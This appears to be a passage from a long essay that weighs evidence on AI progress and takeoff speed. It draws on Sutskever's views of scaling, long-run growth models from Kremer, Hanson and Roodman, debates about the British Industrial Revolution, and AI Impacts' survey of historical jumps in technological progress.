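In Sutskever's account, people in the first age of research tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then they learned that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gave reliably better results with more compute, more data and a larger network. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He also points out that good ideas have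 needed little compute. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips, which he says equal about two of today's.

Patel answered that the transformer became standard only as people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So learning how much the idea mattered took much more compute than finding it.

Sutskever offered no measurements that change around 2020 or 2025. Patel noted that experiments and leading systems kept using more compute after AlexNet, so scaling was going on throughout the age of research. Reasoning models, a new kind of system, appeared during the age of scaling. The periods may well describe what most researchers believed and worked on, but they are much less secure as a claim about what caused progress, because anyone free to place two boundaries can divide almost any history into three ages. A fair test would be to specify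 in advance what should change at each boundary, such as the share of improvement that comes from new methods, and then check whether it did. Sutskever also has a stake in the answer, since he now runs Safe Superintelligence, which is built around new research ideas and has raised less money than its largest rivals.

According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing. He means the ability to generalize, or to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks present models are dramatically worse at this than people. AI systems did keep improving quickly in 2026, as he had said they would, but that doesn't settle whether they lack something that more scaling cannot supply.

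Sutskever expects a system that can learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He thinks that AI needs a breakthrough and that one will probably come. The limits of present methods can show that a breakthrough is needed but not how long it will take, though people often treat the need as a reason to expect a long wait. The wait depends on how many capable people are searching, what they have to work with and how many different ideas would work. If a necessary idea has a 10 percent chance of turning up each year, the chance that it arrives is 41 percent within five years and 88 percent within twenty. Nobody could predict the date from a trend curve, but a twenty-year forecast that left the idea out would probably be wrong.

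## The case for rare changes of speed: output and population over the long run

Christiano and Yudkowsky argue about a technology that people have measured for only a few decades. The record of population and economic output is far longer, and many historians divide it into a few regimes, each with faster growth than the one before.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) compiled such a record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly from earlier scholars' work. The table gives some of his estimates in 1990 dollars. The last column, calculated from those estimates, shows the average doubling time of output since the previous row.

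| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 1,800 years |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | 730 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 130 years |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 49 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 22 years |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, world population grew about 150-fold while income per person rose by about two-thirds. Over the next three centuries, income per person rose almost fifteenfold. The earliest income figure is an assumption, since Roodman used an estimate of bare subsistence.

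### Why living standards stood still

Technology improved a great deal before 1700. Farmers domesticated crops and animals, and smiths learned to work bronze and iron. The English economist Thomas Malthus explained in 1798 why such improvements did not make most people richer, and Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the explanation into a short equation. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and the amount of land is fixed, then

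income per person = *A* / *p*^*s*,

where *s* is land's share of output. More people on the same land means less for each of them.

Suppose a better plough raises *A* by 10 percent. Income per person rises by 10 percent, so more children survive and the population grows. Every extra person lowers income a little, and growth stops only when income is back at its original level, where births just match deaths. If *s* is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, the population ends up 33 percent larger.

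The mechanism also works in reverse. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and by the same equation the survivors' income should have risen by about 14 percent. Historians think European incomes did rise. Roodman's series does not show this rise because he filled gaps in the record by assuming that income and population moved together.

Income per person stayed almost flat for thousands of years even though technology was improving, so population is the better measure of technology for this period. That changes when technology improves faster than the population can grow, because income then rises and stays up. Families also have fewer children at high incomes, which further widens the gap between technological progress and population growth.

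### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted a handful of exponential curves to two million years of world output. He assumed that a new way of producing things begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own fast rate from the start, so the whole economy's growth speeds up once the new part overtakes the old.

In the version he preferred, the old part *x* and the new part *y* combine as

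total = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* near zero spreads it over a long period. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

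| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | by 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson asked what would follow from another speed-up of similar size. The industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to 2.3 weeks if growth sped up 144 times, or 1.3 weeks if it sped up 246 times. The date of such a change is much less certain. Hanson's estimates were 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, depending on how he compared the lengths of earlier growth modes. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

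Two transitions are very few to generalise from, and the forecast depends heavily on how the modes combine. A model that simply adds four modes together fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent. In that model, the latest mode doubles every 15 years, and the next one's doubling time could be anywhere from less than three weeks to four years.

The 6.3-year doubling time also looks too short. The world economy has never doubled that quickly, and Hanson's preferred model accounts for this by treating the change to industry as only half complete. His fitted numbers imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It actually doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold with the allowance for better products that his data include. Hanson also tested both versions of the model by refitting them to data ending in 1900. The version that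 uses simple addition predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the change to industry forty years too late.

### One accelerating curve

Kremer explained the same history without any regimes. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because everyone can use an idea without using it up, twice as many people should improve technology twice as fast:

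growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*,

where *g* is the inventiveness of one person. While income stays at the Malthusian level, *p*^*s* rises in proportion to *A*, so population grows 1/*s* times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of *p* = (*g*/*s*) × *p*.

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2,000 years, so the population becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that date as Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent a year. Kremer's fuller model allows for the slowdown since then because it includes the fall in births at high incomes.

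Kremer compared population with its later growth rate over a million years and found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as his theory requires. He also tested for a break in 1800, when a new growth regime should appear. He found none in the data up to 1990, but could find one when he left out the slowdown after 1970. The recent fall in births may therefore make an earlier change of speed harder to detect.

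His other test used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several landmasses off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have progressed faster. By about 1500, just after Columbus, they stood as follows.

| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
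| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs, and Tasmania had no boomerangs. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the chance of the five places falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

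The sizes of the differences fit less well. The equation reaches the largest landmass's density by 1500 only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's worldwide estimate, and even then it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. A larger landmass also has more species to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The comparison also does little to distinguish one smooth acceleration from a few regimes. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only above a certain size of economy, or that a larger economy has more chances to find one, and either would also put the large landmasses ahead.

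### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's equation gives a single path, but plagues and wars pushed the real one around. Roodman therefore added random shocks and let the data decide how strongly size affects growth. In rough form his equation is

growth rate of output = *k* × (output)^*B* + *δ* + random shock,

where *δ* is a small allowance for decay. A *B* of zero means ordinary exponential growth, and a *B* of one means that growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's equation. Roodman's preferred estimate was 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. That is still enough to send output to infinity at a finite date, with 2047 as the middle estimate. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, and as a hint that growth is unstable.

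*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, describes twenty simulations of economic history starting in 10,000 BCE. One economy took off before 3000 BCE, while others had still not taken off by 5000 CE. A takeoff was nearly certain in this model, but its date depended on chance.

Roodman then tested whether chance could explain the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if the dates had been chosen in advance. He tested fourteen dates, so the chance of finding such a run among them is nearer one in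 a hundred. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

Roodman also argues against regimes on the grounds that steady growth is hard to explain. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output, it adds four times as much to each input in the next round, which triples each input and raises output ninefold. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and he knows of no equally simple theory that explains why.

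### How much the early figures can show

All these models rely on estimates for periods that left few records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, questioned whether such estimates can distinguish one smooth acceleration from a few separate steps. One database that Roodman consulted gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Published population series rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

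In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel gave a statistical version of the objection. He fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data ending in 1700, and the plausible values of the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to steady exponential growth. He put little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

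Christiano preferred a cruder comparison. In Roodman's figures, economic output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output by about 13,000, but the figures show only about 50-fold growth, which suggests that growth sped up at some point before 1700. Christiano acknowledged that this result depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would imply about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is far more plausible. The 75 percent uncertainty for the year 1 is large enough to allow an error of that size.

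Even if the growth rate did change, the comparison does not show that it changed smoothly. In Roodman's figures, nearly all the slow growth comes before 5000 BCE, when the population was about 5 million. If it had then grown at a constant rate to reach 603 million in 1700, it would have been 179 million in the year 1, close to Roodman's estimate of 168 million. Hanson's model puts the switch from hunting to farming at almost the same date, so it explains the slow early growth equally well. Population also grew more slowly in the thousand years after the year 1 than in the thousand years before it.

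Roodman checked whether errors in the early data would change his results. He scaled the oldest figures up or down by a factor of nearly three and the newer ones by less, and the middle date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this tilts the whole curve at once, so it does not test the effect of errors in particular centuries, which is the test needed to tell a smooth trend from a sudden change.

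Better evidence may come from archaeology. Researchers can estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and some of this work suggests that population growth surged in different regions when intensive farming began there. Roodman called this evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay. Christiano suspected that researchers might be using the surge in growth to decide when "intensive" farming began. Garfinkel could not rule that out, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the evidence was nearly useless for this question.

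They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel pointed out that industrial economies differ from farming ones in many ways, including their energy sources, transport, schooling, finance and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden step less likely, because separate causes would normally change at different times and add up to a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel thought that these causes had changed within a few centuries of each other, and that some may have set off others. Historians have proposed several such chains of causes for Britain, though he found none of them fully satisfying.

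Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts were about equally plausible, and Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes. Choosing between them makes only a limited difference to forecasts, because Hanson's regimes and Roodman's curve both make much faster growth this century a serious possibility. Christiano thinks past accelerations are reason enough to take that possibility seriously. A change of regime would come with less warning, however. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, growth in the first noticeable year is only 6 percent higher than the year before, and within six years the economy has expanded by more than it had in the previous two million years.

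### Forecasts from 1700

Someone in 1700 who simply extended Hanson's farming mode would have expected world output to grow by 18 percent by 1913. It grew sevenfold.

Kremer's model does better, though less well than its fit to the whole record suggests. With his final estimate of 0.52 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, the model starts from his 1700 population of 610 million and predicts almost exactly his 1800 figure of 900 million. But that estimate uses data from after 1700. A line through zero fitted only to his figures up to 1700 gives about 0.29 points per billion, which predicts about 740 million people in 1800 and 950 million in 1900, when the actual population was 1,625 million. A forecaster using it would have been right that growth would speed up, but would have missed most of the increase in population.

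Roodman's model gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Fitted to the same period, it gave about a 5 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was, so a forecaster who trusted it would have considered an industrial revolution on that scale unlikely but possible.

In 1700, Hanson's method could also have predicted a new mode, though from only one earlier transition in output. In his fitted figures, the farming economy grew 246 times as fast as the hunting economy. If the next mode sped up growth by the same factor, output would double every 3.7 years. The industrial economy has taken about 20 years, so this forecast is too fast but much closer than the farming era's 909 years. The method would have done far worse on timing, because output doubled about nine times under hunting, and nine doublings under farming would have put the next change at around the year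 3200.

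## Was the Industrial Revolution bound to happen?

The acceleration in growth that a forecaster in 1700 would have missed appeared first in England. English wage and population records go back to the thirteenth century, so historians know more about this escape from stagnation than about any other. They still disagree about when it began, how sudden it was and whether it had to happen.

### When English growth began

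Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used these records to estimate productivity, meaning how much people produce from a given amount of land, labour and equipment. Their simplest model is in effect Kremer's Malthusian equation with wages in place of income per person, and its exponent measures how steeply wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death lets them estimate this exponent because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an exponent of 0.70, which implies that wages should rise by about 62 percent if the population halves. Any further rise must come from higher productivity.

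Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the English population, and wages rose a great deal. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more, as they did later in the seventeenth century. A fuller model, which adds equipment and population dynamics, estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2 percent per decade, productivity takes 350 years to double.

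The size of the nineteenth-century speed-up depends on how the model treats land. Horses, firewood and human muscle all need land to feed or grow them, but coal does not. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and more than nine-tenths in 1850. The 5 percent figure comes from a model in which land becomes less important. If the model holds land's importance fixed, estimated productivity growth after 1800 is 16 percent per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues think the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants, so how sharply growth accelerated is partly a matter of definition.

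The earlier date matters because a well-known theory attributes growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. In all their models, 1600 is the most likely date for the start of growth, but it is far from certain. The simplest model gives a 73 percent chance that growth began before 1680.

Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that the divergence began around 1800. He uses national accounts that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reconstructed. Nearly all the growth in English income per person between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, when the population was falling. The accounts put income per person 135 percent higher in 1750 than in 1270, but without the growth in those two periods it would have been 12 percent higher.

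Goldstone also distrusts the accounts for the years after 1750, which show farm output growing faster than the population. They imply that around 1800 the average person in Britain had 84 pounds of meat a year, slightly more than the beef and pork eaten per person in China in 2018. Most other estimates show farm output per person falling by about a quarter. That correction lowers estimated growth in income per person in the late eighteenth century from 0.39 to 0.20 percent a year.

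The two dates are closer together than they look, because in a Malthusian economy productivity can grow for a long time before incomes do. Between 1730 and 1800, English productivity rose while real wages fell slightly.

### Slow totals, fast cotton

Until the 1980s, the standard figures, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed the British economy speeding up sharply after 1780. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then lowered the estimates of growth. Harley found that earlier indexes of industrial output had given too much weight to cotton and overseas trade, and that industry had grown about a third more slowly than people thought. Crafts estimated that income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year from 1801 to 1831, compared with Deane and Cole's estimate of about 1.6 percent. If the economy grew more slowly but reached the same level, Britain must have been richer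 at the start.

Both men accepted that some industries changed very fast. Between 1770 and 1841, British cotton output grew about 125-fold and metal output about 14-fold, while farm output doubled and services grew 2.5-fold.

A hypothetical economy shows how both can be true. Suppose cotton makes up 1 percent of output and grows by 7 percent a year, roughly its historical rate, while everything else grows by 1 percent.

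| Year | Cotton | Everything else | Cotton's share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 121 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 15 | 147 | 9% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 58 | 180 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 80 | 224 | 219 | 51% | 4.0% |

After twenty years cotton output has nearly quadrupled, but total growth has risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any eighteenth-century statistician to detect. The example overstates cotton's effect in the later years, because cotton goods also became much cheaper. Relative to wages they cost about 7.5 times as much in 1770 as in 1841, so the 125-fold rise in quantity was only about a 17-fold rise in value. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, describes a long delay before steam power also had any significant effect on productivity.

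The main dispute is over the rest of the economy. The economist Deirdre McCloskey estimated how much each part of the economy contributed to British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts and Harley each revised her figures. The table gives all three sets of estimates in percentage points a year.

| Part of the economy | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
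| Other textiles, iron and transport | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Farming | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

McCloskey and Crafts differ only on "everything else", a category that covers hundreds of trades from pottery to printing. If Crafts is right, those trades barely improved, and a handful of industries accounted for nearly all the improvement.

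The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national totals are a poor measure of the change. Small workshops in supposedly traditional trades were adopting new products, hand tools and ways of dividing up work. Statistics of the period record such changes badly, and they record little of the work of women and children. Regions such as Lancashire were transformed while the national average hardly changed.

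Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, used trade to test how broadly British industry had improved, without relying on the disputed output figures. In standard trade theory, a country exports the goods it is comparatively best at making. If Britain had improved only at cotton and iron, its success in those industries would have raised British costs, and it should have begun importing most other manufactures. It kept exporting them, so Temin concluded that improvement had been broad.

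Harley and Crafts answered with a computer model of Britain and its trading partners. Britain's growing population needed imported food. Cotton exports could not pay for all of it, because cotton goods fell in price as exports rose, so older industries went on exporting too. The model assumed no technical progress in these older industries, yet their simulated exports grew 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the recorded 2.1-fold. The model did badly on metals, with simulated exports growing 31-fold compared with a recorded 4.5-fold. Still, it shows that Temin's evidence can also fit the narrow view, which makes his test much less decisive.

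If a few machines in a few industries supplied most of the growth, the timing of the Industrial Revolution may have depended on a few inventors, and therefore on chance. If hundreds of trades were improving at the same time, one lucky invention can't explain the growth, and the cause must be something the trades shared.

### Wages, coal, colonies and knowledge

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks the shared cause was prices. By the eighteenth century British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that used coal to save labour paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. His strongest example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. He calculated that a jenny returned about 38 percent a year on its purchase price in England and 2.5 percent in France. On this view, French inventors could have built a jenny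 but had little reason to.

The main objection is that employers care about the cost of getting work done, not the daily wage. The farming writer Arthur Young noticed in 1790 that labour tended to be cheapest in practice where wages were highest. If English workers earned 50% more than French ones and did 50% more work in a day, high wages gave no extra reason to mechanise. In the 1970s, Crafts argued that a pound saved on materials is worth as much to a firm as a pound saved on wages, so expensive labour does not obviously produce more invention overall, though it may steer invention towards saving labour.

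In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China. He found that in the eighteenth century the two were about equally prosperous and equally short of land for food, fuel and fibre. He argued that England escaped this land shortage through two pieces of luck. Its coal lay near its cities, in wet mines where even a very inefficient steam engine was worth using as a pump, whereas China's main deposits were far from the delta. The Americas also supplied England with cotton, sugar and timber that would have taken millions of acres to produce at home.

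The evidence for the American half of this argument is weaker. *Made in America?* (2008) used a model of the world economy to simulate Britain without its American trade. It found that trade as a whole was vital, but did not support the claim that the New World was decisive. Coal is harder to dismiss, since nothing else could have supplied the energy Britain was using by 1850. But England already got half its energy from coal in 1700, before it had a working steam industry, so having coal was not enough to start the Industrial Revolution.

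Joel Mokyr gives more weight to ideas. He distinguishes knowledge of how nature works, such as the fact that air has weight, from knowledge of how to do things, such as how to build a pump. He argues that in most societies craftsmen improved their techniques without knowing why they worked, and soon ran out of improvements. In eighteenth-century Britain, scientists and craftsmen read each other's work and talked to each other, so each kind of knowledge helped people improve the other and progress did not stall.

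*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tested Mokyr's theory by sorting English publications into these two kinds of knowledge. Both began to grow slowly after 1700 and much faster by the middle of the century, with practical works speeding up most. Mokyr would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if a richer country simply bought more technical books. The theory also fits the steam engine, which drew on the science of air pressure, better than the spinning jenny, which needed no science that a medieval carpenter lacked.

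In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a theory in which a stagnant economy eventually takes off by itself. As in Kremer's model, technology improves faster as the population grows. Once it changes quickly enough to give educated people a clear advantage, parents have fewer children and school them better. Those children go on to improve technology even faster, and smaller families keep population growth from absorbing the gains.

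The theory does not fit the timing and location of industrialisation well. English families did not become markedly smaller until the late nineteenth century, about a hundred years after the first factories. China had about 150 million people in 1700, some thirty times as many as England, but did not industrialise first. Galor and Weil may well be right that pressures were slowly building everywhere, but such a theory is also consistent with a takeoff centuries earlier or later.

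### England, France and luck

All of these accounts except the last look for something special about Britain. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975, published in a journal in 1977), Crafts questioned whether there had to be anything special. He argued that historians knew Britain came first and had inferred from this that it must have been better placed.

He took up the common view that two inventions were decisive, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine driven by a water wheel. Inventors search without knowing what they will find or when. Demand, prices and scientific knowledge affect their odds of success, but a country with worse odds can still make the inventions first. Similarly, Walsall, a minor football club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup in the 1932–33 season, and the result didn't show that Walsall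 was the better team.

Crafts then showed that France had not looked like an also-ran. He used figures that the economic historian W. W. Rostow had compiled.

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
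| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
| Income per person (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

France also granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and French inventors came close to the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. The comparison slightly favours France because it had almost three times as many people. Britain used nearly twice as much cotton per person in 1780, although it had the new machines by then.

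If France had a 5 percent chance of making the decisive inventions in any given year and England had a 4 percent chance, England would still make them first about 44 percent of the time. Crafts added that the effect of early luck can grow, since the country that makes one key invention is far more likely to make the next. Britain's obvious superiority in 1790 is therefore weak evidence about its prospects in 1740.

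He overstated the point when he wrote that a single result permits no inference about the odds beforehand. If one historian thinks England was twice as likely as France to succeed in any year, and another thinks the reverse, the fact that England succeeded first favours the first view by two to one. That is some evidence, but historians had drawn much stronger conclusions than it supports.

Rostow answered in 1978 with a comment called "No Random Walk". He had already argued that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put inventions to use. The number of attempts matters because luck tends to even out over many of them. If two equally matched countries competed for ten separate inventions, a particular country would have about a 1 percent chance of winning nine or more. Britain did lead in steam, iron and machine tools as well as cotton.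 But the calculation assumes that the contests were independent, which Crafts denied.

Crafts later softened his position partly, accepting in his 1995 article *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* that modern growth theorists would easily find more potential for growth in eighteenth-century Britain than in France. But he still treated the great inventions as shocks from outside the economy, and found it hard to explain why growth sped up when it did.

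His most useful step was to separate why England came first from why an industrial revolution happened in the eighteenth century. If the chance of one starting somewhere in Europe was 5 percent each year from 1700, the chance of one starting by 1800 was over 99 percent. Which country came first could then be a matter of luck, even though an industrial revolution was close to certain. If France had industrialized first, the long-run curve of world output would look much the same.

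### Growth that faded

Earlier history gives some reason to doubt Crafts's assumption that Europe in 1700 was already likely to industrialise. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) collected cases in which population, living standards and technology rose together for a time and then stopped. These efflorescences, as he calls them, include classical Athens, Rome, Baghdad under the caliphs, Song China and Golden Age Holland.

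Holland has the best figures. Between the 1540s and the 1590s its income per person rose by 56 percent while its population grew by 37 percent. Dutch shipbuilders, brewers and engineers had made a cluster of improvements, and trade boomed. Then growth in income per person ended. In the first years of the nineteenth century, income per person was 4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

Song China in 1020 had ten times as many people as Britain in 1650, and its income per person was within 10 percent of Britain's. China regained that income level about seven centuries later, but income again stopped rising. In *Economic Revolution*, Edwards (2013) considers the Song expansion an economic revolution, though one that was slower than the Industrial Revolution and not based on science.

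Goldstone argues that each burst came from a limited set of innovations, and that once these had spread, population growth absorbed whatever gains were left. The English estimates help explain why the good times could last so long. When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for changes in days worked, they estimate that a population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague, so population grew slowly even when wages were high. Productivity growth of just 3 percent per decade could eventually double wages, which would fall back only gradually after that growth stopped.

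Whether sustained growth had to start somewhere depends on whether each of these episodes could have led to it. If each had a 10 percent chance of turning into lasting growth, seven of them would give about an even chance of at least one success, and further attempts would have raised the odds. But the earlier episodes may have had no chance. Goldstone leans toward this view. He thinks lasting growth needed engines that burn fossil fuel, experimental science and a large class of craftsmen who understood both, and that this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere but Britain.

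The sociologist Joseph Bryant objected that a change on this scale could not have been a sudden accident and must have been long in preparation. Goldstone defended the idea of a late, contingent jump. Both seem partly right. In England, two centuries of slow productivity improvement came before the fast growth, but Holland's improvements had not led to fast growth. Such preparation may have been necessary without making the outcome certain.

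The hardest question to settle is when industrialisation would have happened without Britain. Rostow believed that continental Europe or the United States would have industrialised before long, with cotton again the leading industry. The French near-misses support him, but only on the jenny. Goldstone's view implies a wait of centuries, and he can point to the Dutch, who had capital, skills, trade and high wages but went two hundred years without industrialising. France, Belgium and the United States built factories within a few decades of Britain, but with British machines and often British mechanics, so their speed shows how fast the technology could spread, not how long they would have taken to invent it.

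## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Industrial growth took off only once, so nobody can count how often such takeoffs come early, late or not at all. Jumps in individual technologies are easier to count. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected historical data on 38 measures of progress, from the height of the tallest structure to the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and looked for jumps. Katja Grace, who led the project, reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that ten events had each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend.

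### Counting jumps

Friends, readers and strangers on the internet suggested about ninety suspected cases of abrupt progress to the researchers, some in the hope of a cash reward. The researchers also searched for steep-looking graphs. They then selected promising cases for which they could find data.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken on the earlier trend, minus the years that had passed since the previous record. For example, if a measure had been gaining 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else.

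They counted any jump that was more than ten years ahead of the trend and called it large if it reached a hundred years. A researcher then judged, subjectively, whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Of the 88 jumps in the data, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can break records on several measures.

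| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BCE | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
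| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest height of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

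The George Washington Bridge is the easiest case to check. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the record span for a suspension bridge as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge beat that record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken about 130 years at the earlier pace.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend depends on what is measured. The 1858 transatlantic cable was two thousand years ahead of the trend for sending short messages quickly, but it may have been no improvement for long ones. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

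Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any given year, or roughly 1 percent per decade. These jumps were large enough to account for about 14 percent of total progress. Measured on a logarithmic scale, their share was 16 percent, which is close to Christiano's guess that a tenth of progress comes from big jumps, though he may have meant smaller jumps. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

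### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to a little under twice. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace, assuming an exponential trend, and at more than 3,000 years under other reasonable trends.

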